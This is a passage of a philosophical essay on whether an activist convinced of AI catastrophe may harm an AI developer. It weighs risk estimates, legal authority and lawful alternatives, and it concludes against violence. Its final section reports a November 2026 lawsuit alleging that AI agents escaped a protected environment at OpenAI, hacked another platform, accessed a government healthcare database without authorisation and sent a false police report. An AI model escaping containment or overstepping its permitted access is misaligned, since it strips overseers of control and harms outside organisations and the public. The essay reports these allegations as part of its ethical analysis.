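Theo's reasoning has the same gap as Mara's. He rationally believes that a catastrophe is unlikely, and he concludes that he may carry on because his work would be permissible if he were right. But he knows that some competent people think the danger is far greater. If a rational belief is not enough to permit Mara to inflict harm, it is not obviously enough to permit Theo to expose billions of people to a risk. Matheson's Moral Caution principle also seems to count against his carrying on, since there is normally nothing wrong with declining to train a larger model. So does the unilateralist's curse, because if several companies could each build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to build it first.

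Expert opinion helps Theo less than he might expect. Most experts put the risk well below 0.6, but he also needs them to agree that it is small enough to impose on everybody. Someone who accepts his figure of 0.02 may find that risk appalling. Most AI researchers in the survey Sandle reported would rather slow down or stop. Some developers are also more worried than Theo. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That need not mean the death of a tenth of humanity, but a developer who believes the chance is that high can hardly defend the work by calling disaster a remote possibility.

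Theo has a great deal to justify even on his own estimate. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a 0.02 chance of it gives each person on Earth, on average, a 1 in 500 chance of being killed. Suppose Theo's work accounts for a hundredth of that risk. He then adds 1 in 50,000 to each person's risk, which comes to 160,000 expected deaths across eight billion people. Mara's dissent makes his position worse. If he pooled his estimate with hers and arrived at 0.15, the expected deaths would rise to 1.2 million.

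### How far the developer's replies go

Theo can say that he doesn't intend to hurt anybody. Mara would injure a particular person on purpose, while the harm he risks may never happen. Many philosophers think that intending a harm is worse than risking one, and nobody would be allowed to drive if we treated the two alike. This explains why Mara needs a stronger justification than Theo does for the same amount of expected harm, but it doesn't let him impose any risk he likes. In Lazar's example, Allie didn't want anyone to die when she demolished a building, but she still had to find out whether it was empty. We also know from long experience roughly how dangerous driving is, whereas nobody has comparable experience of the systems Theo is building.

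Waiting may also do harm, because if advanced AI would lead to new treatments, some people who could have lived will die during a delay. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The delay then saves lives on average only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.00125. That is a sixteenth of the risk if the risk is 0.02, but less than a hundredth if it is 0.15. Whether to wait therefore depends on how great the danger is and whether anyone would use the extra year to make AI safer.

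This is a serious reply, but it relies on its own contested forecast of how many lives AI will save and how soon. Theo can't dismiss Mara's forecast as too speculative to act on and then justify his work with an equally speculative one. And if his rivals would carry on without him, his withdrawal would hardly delay the treatments. He might use that point to excuse staying, since others would create the danger anyway. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* grants that other researchers would replace anyone who left, but leaves open whether this excuses those who stay. McMahan gives the same excuse little weight when soldiers use it.

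Theo's work is also legal, whereas assault is a crime. He could fairly complain if a private person such as Mara punished him for something the law allows. But the legality of his work does much less to justify it to the public. ABC News reports that the US Congress has so far stopped short of regulating AI and that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. A legislature does not decide a question in Theo's favour by leaving it alone, and legal work can be gravely wrong, as selling asbestos was once its makers knew what it did to people's lungs. One country also cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggests that cities or countries can make their own rules about something like cigarette smoke, which harms people nearby, but that a product able to kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties.

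Theo's best reply is probably that the people he endangers may gain from his work, while he would gain nothing from being injured by Mara. This reply is most convincing where the benefits reach those who bear the risk and existing systems could not provide them. Better use of present models might provide much of what people hope for from AI, so only the additional benefits of more capable models count in his favour, and he has to weigh those against the additional danger.

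So dissent does not defeat Theo's permission as easily as it defeats Mara's. She has no case for the injury unless her forecast is right, while he can appeal to benefits that many of his critics also accept. But none of the four replies shows that he is entitled to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

### If neither of them may go ahead

If the replies fail and Theo's permission is defeated, he should stop training the system. Mara should still not injure him, even if he continues, because her duty does not depend on his doing what he ought to do.

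She might object that people can lose rights by wrongfully endangering others. Theo's wrongdoing may make it more likely that he is liable to defensive harm, but liability was only one of the four factors in her calculation. Even if she became certain of it, the chance that the injury is both justified and effective would only double, from 0.003 to 0.006. His wrongdoing does not make the injury more likely to prevent a catastrophe or remove the milder options. If violence would have raised the risk on balance when he was blameless, it would still raise it now.

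Theo could also act wrongly without threatening anyone. If no catastrophe is coming, he has been reckless, but Mara would avert nothing by injuring him, and on the view that liability depends on the facts, he would not be liable to be harmed. Similarly, a landlord who stores gas cylinders in a stairwell does wrong even if they never explode. The tenants may report or sue the landlord, or perhaps carry the cylinders outside, but they may not injure the landlord, because that would not remove the cylinders.

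### Deciding who may act

Theo and Mara may never agree about the danger, but they could still agree on who should decide what to do about it. *Kant's positivism* (Waldron, 2009) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, and argues that how we think about this disagreement affects how we should think about law. Waldron's example is a community divided over whether parents may cut a surviving child out of their will. If every executor followed their own idea of justice, a child's inheritance would depend on who handled the estate. Under a statute, the same rule applies to every family, and those who voted against it can still think it unjust.

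Kant drew a stronger conclusion. In lectures that Ripstein (2009) quotes in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Kant tells people to stop seeking right according to their own judgement and to let the legislator determine what is right and the judge rule on particular cases. *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law* (2021) explains why. If I act on my own judgement of what is right when you disagree, I implicitly claim that my judgement has authority over both of us simply because it is mine.

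Mara would deny claiming this. She would say she is acting because a catastrophe is coming, not because she is the one who believes it. The same article treats this kind of reply as a powerful objection to Kant. But Theo can give the same reply about his own belief, and neither can show the other who is right. If sincerity were enough to authorise Mara to use force against Theo, it would also authorise him to impose his risks on her.

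The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that one has the disease, while a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a reason to drive no faster than 55, and a driver who thinks 65 would be safe need not change her mind. Courts and legislatures have the second kind of authority, so Mara can obey a decision against her and keep her credence at 0.6, and Theo can obey a ban he considers foolish. Many philosophers, following Joseph Raz, think that such a decision replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. This would explain why Mara can't reopen the question every time she feels more certain.

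Even so, authority has limits. A manager can decide how employees do their work but not whether they do something immoral, and most theorists think a state must meet demanding conditions before anyone has to obey it. Some believe a state needs the consent of the people it governs, and that hardly any state has that consent. Mara might say that she never agreed to let courts or voters decide about human survival. But if authority requires consent, she has no authority over Theo, who never agreed to let her decide either.

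Equality gives people a further reason to obey democratic laws. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) defends the idea that someone who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals. This would count against a company that secretly broke a democratic ban on training more capable systems, as it does against a private person who breaks the law on assault. It counts less against Theo while no such ban exists.

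In *On the Law of War*, a lecture from June 1539, Vitoria argues that a prince with the authority to go to war must still listen to others, because his own belief in the justice of his cause is not always enough. Princes nearly always think their cause is just, so if belief were sufficient, most wars would be just on both sides and nobody in them could rightly be killed. The prince must examine the cause with great care and hear the reasons of those who oppose the war as unjust. He must also consult wise people who speak freely and without anger, bitterness or greed. Vitoria did not want the decision to rest on the prince's judgement alone, or even on that of a few people.

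These requirements fit the dispute over AI well. Mara has listened to her peers, but Vitoria was advising rulers, and she is not one. Theo may have listened to safety researchers, but they are hardly the disinterested advisers Vitoria had in mind if he pays them or their colleagues stand to become rich. A legislature considering a ban would have to hear people who think the danger is imaginary as well as people like Mara. Vitoria requires that opponents be heard but does not let them veto the decision. That is about as much weight as dissent should have in a lawful decision, because if dissenters had a veto, governments could never prevent a disaster that some experts thought unlikely.

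### When the procedure is slow, captured or absent

A public procedure may take too long, or the companies it is meant to regulate may control it. Mara could then cite Vitoria, who thought that if one city in a kingdom attacked another and the king lacked the courage to act, the injured city could make war itself. He also thought that even a private person could attack first if there was no other protection from wrong. This is plausible. One reason we leave our defence to public authorities is that they defend us, so we have less reason to leave it to them when they don't.

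Mara can also point out that a court can still compensate a cheated tenant after a slow decision, but no court could compensate people for extinction. She also has some grounds for impatience. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. It asks companies for outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) it sets no mandatory timetable or penalties. If AI companies had also bought off the legislature, she would be waiting for a fair decision that would never come.

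On the other side, Vitoria's injured city was already under attack, whereas Mara is predicting a danger. He otherwise allowed private people to defend themselves only at the moment of danger. People also dispute whether a procedure has been captured, and those who lose a political argument readily believe that it was. If Mara's own judgment that the legislature was captured could release her from its decisions, the procedure would bind only people who were content with it. Theo could also free himself by deciding that frightened activists had captured the regulators.

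A slow procedure can also be useful. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson then said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, but it shows that a leading developer can stop within months, without anyone being hurt and before any judge has ruled.

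A broken procedure also does not make violence effective. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that nonviolent civil movements have more often achieved their stated goals, especially in countries with functioning police, and that movements that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

If Mara has good evidence of capture, she may be justified in going further, perhaps to open and peaceful disobedience that injures nobody. Kant thought that where no procedure exists, as may be the case between countries, people have an obligation to create one. Although restraint would be a disaster if Mara were right about everything, the case against injuring people seems stronger even here, because people who are wrong about the danger can use every argument for an exception too.

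### Ranking the acts that remain

Mara still has many options, and we can compare them by how much harm each would do if her forecast were wrong, how easily people could reverse it, and who else would have to agree first.

| Act | Harm if the forecast is wrong | Chance to reverse it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Usually little | Others can answer it | Nobody |
| Refusal to take part | An employer loses a worker | She can return, or someone else can take the job | Nobody |
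| Litigation | Legal costs, and perhaps a long delay to useful products | Courts can lift an order but cannot give back lost time | A judge |
| Legislation | Possibly very large costs to many people | Legislators can repeal it, with the same loss of time | A majority of legislators |
| Injuring Theo | A serious injury | Often none | Nobody |

The lawful acts that could do the most harm also need the most agreement from other people. Injuring Theo, by contrast, does grave and often permanent harm on one person's judgment alone.

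Legislation can do more harm than the table may suggest. The treaty that Yudkowsky supports would put the chips for training large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, states might enforce it by military force, which could do far more damage than any single assault. Yudkowsky defends the treaty by arguing that lawful force is predictable, so people can learn the rules and avoid it. Theo could comply with a ban and be safe, but he couldn't know in advance which private person might decide that he deserved to be hurt, or what he would have to do to prevent it. Predictable force can still be unjust, as Yudkowsky admits, so legislators also need to hear the objections and choose the mildest law that would work.

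Argument can also do harm. If Mara told an angry audience that only force could save them, she would share responsibility for what they did next. The comparison also applies to Theo. He can withdraw a model that runs on his company's own computers, but not one he has published for anyone to download, so he should need much more confidence before publishing.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another organisation's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. It also alleges that agents gained unauthorised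 access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Their legal case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
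- deploying AI so advanced that it could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into outside computers;
- deploying AI that its own developers may be unable to contain.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health and enjoyment. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. According to EconoTimes, they also want to stop the companies from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

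The nonprofits are also acting on a contested belief in a way that could harm other people. If they are wrong about the danger, the freeze could deprive patients of treatments as well as cost the companies money. Unlike Mara, they have to persuade a judge first, and the companies can answer them. The judge can examine whether the agents broke into those systems, and whether a narrower order would be enough, without deciding if the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6 or 0.02. The nonprofits also quote the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement in a securities filing that same week that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. These warnings make it hard for the companies to claim that only outsiders are worried, but they don't by themselves show that the companies violated California law.

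Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. A similar case suggests that the result could be mixed. Environmental nonprofits sued Exxon Mobil over plastic waste under the same unfair competition law and for public nuisance. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of that case and let the rest continue (*Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). However, plastic waste already exists, while the worst harm in the AI case is a prediction.

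State governments have asked for less. Florida's request, which was still pending in mid-November, would let OpenAI build new models under outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and according to Claims Journal they want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. If the fear of catastrophe is exaggerated, conditions like these would probably harm the public less than a freeze. If the fear is justified, they may not be enough. The freeze may not be enough either, because developers outside the case could continue, but none of the five companies in the case could argue that the other four would take its place.

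If the judge refuses the freeze, the nonprofits can appeal or take their evidence to legislators. Mara can keep her credence at 0.6, because a ruling on unfair competition would not be evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Neither that ruling nor a ruling that Theo's work was unlawful would permit her to injure him.
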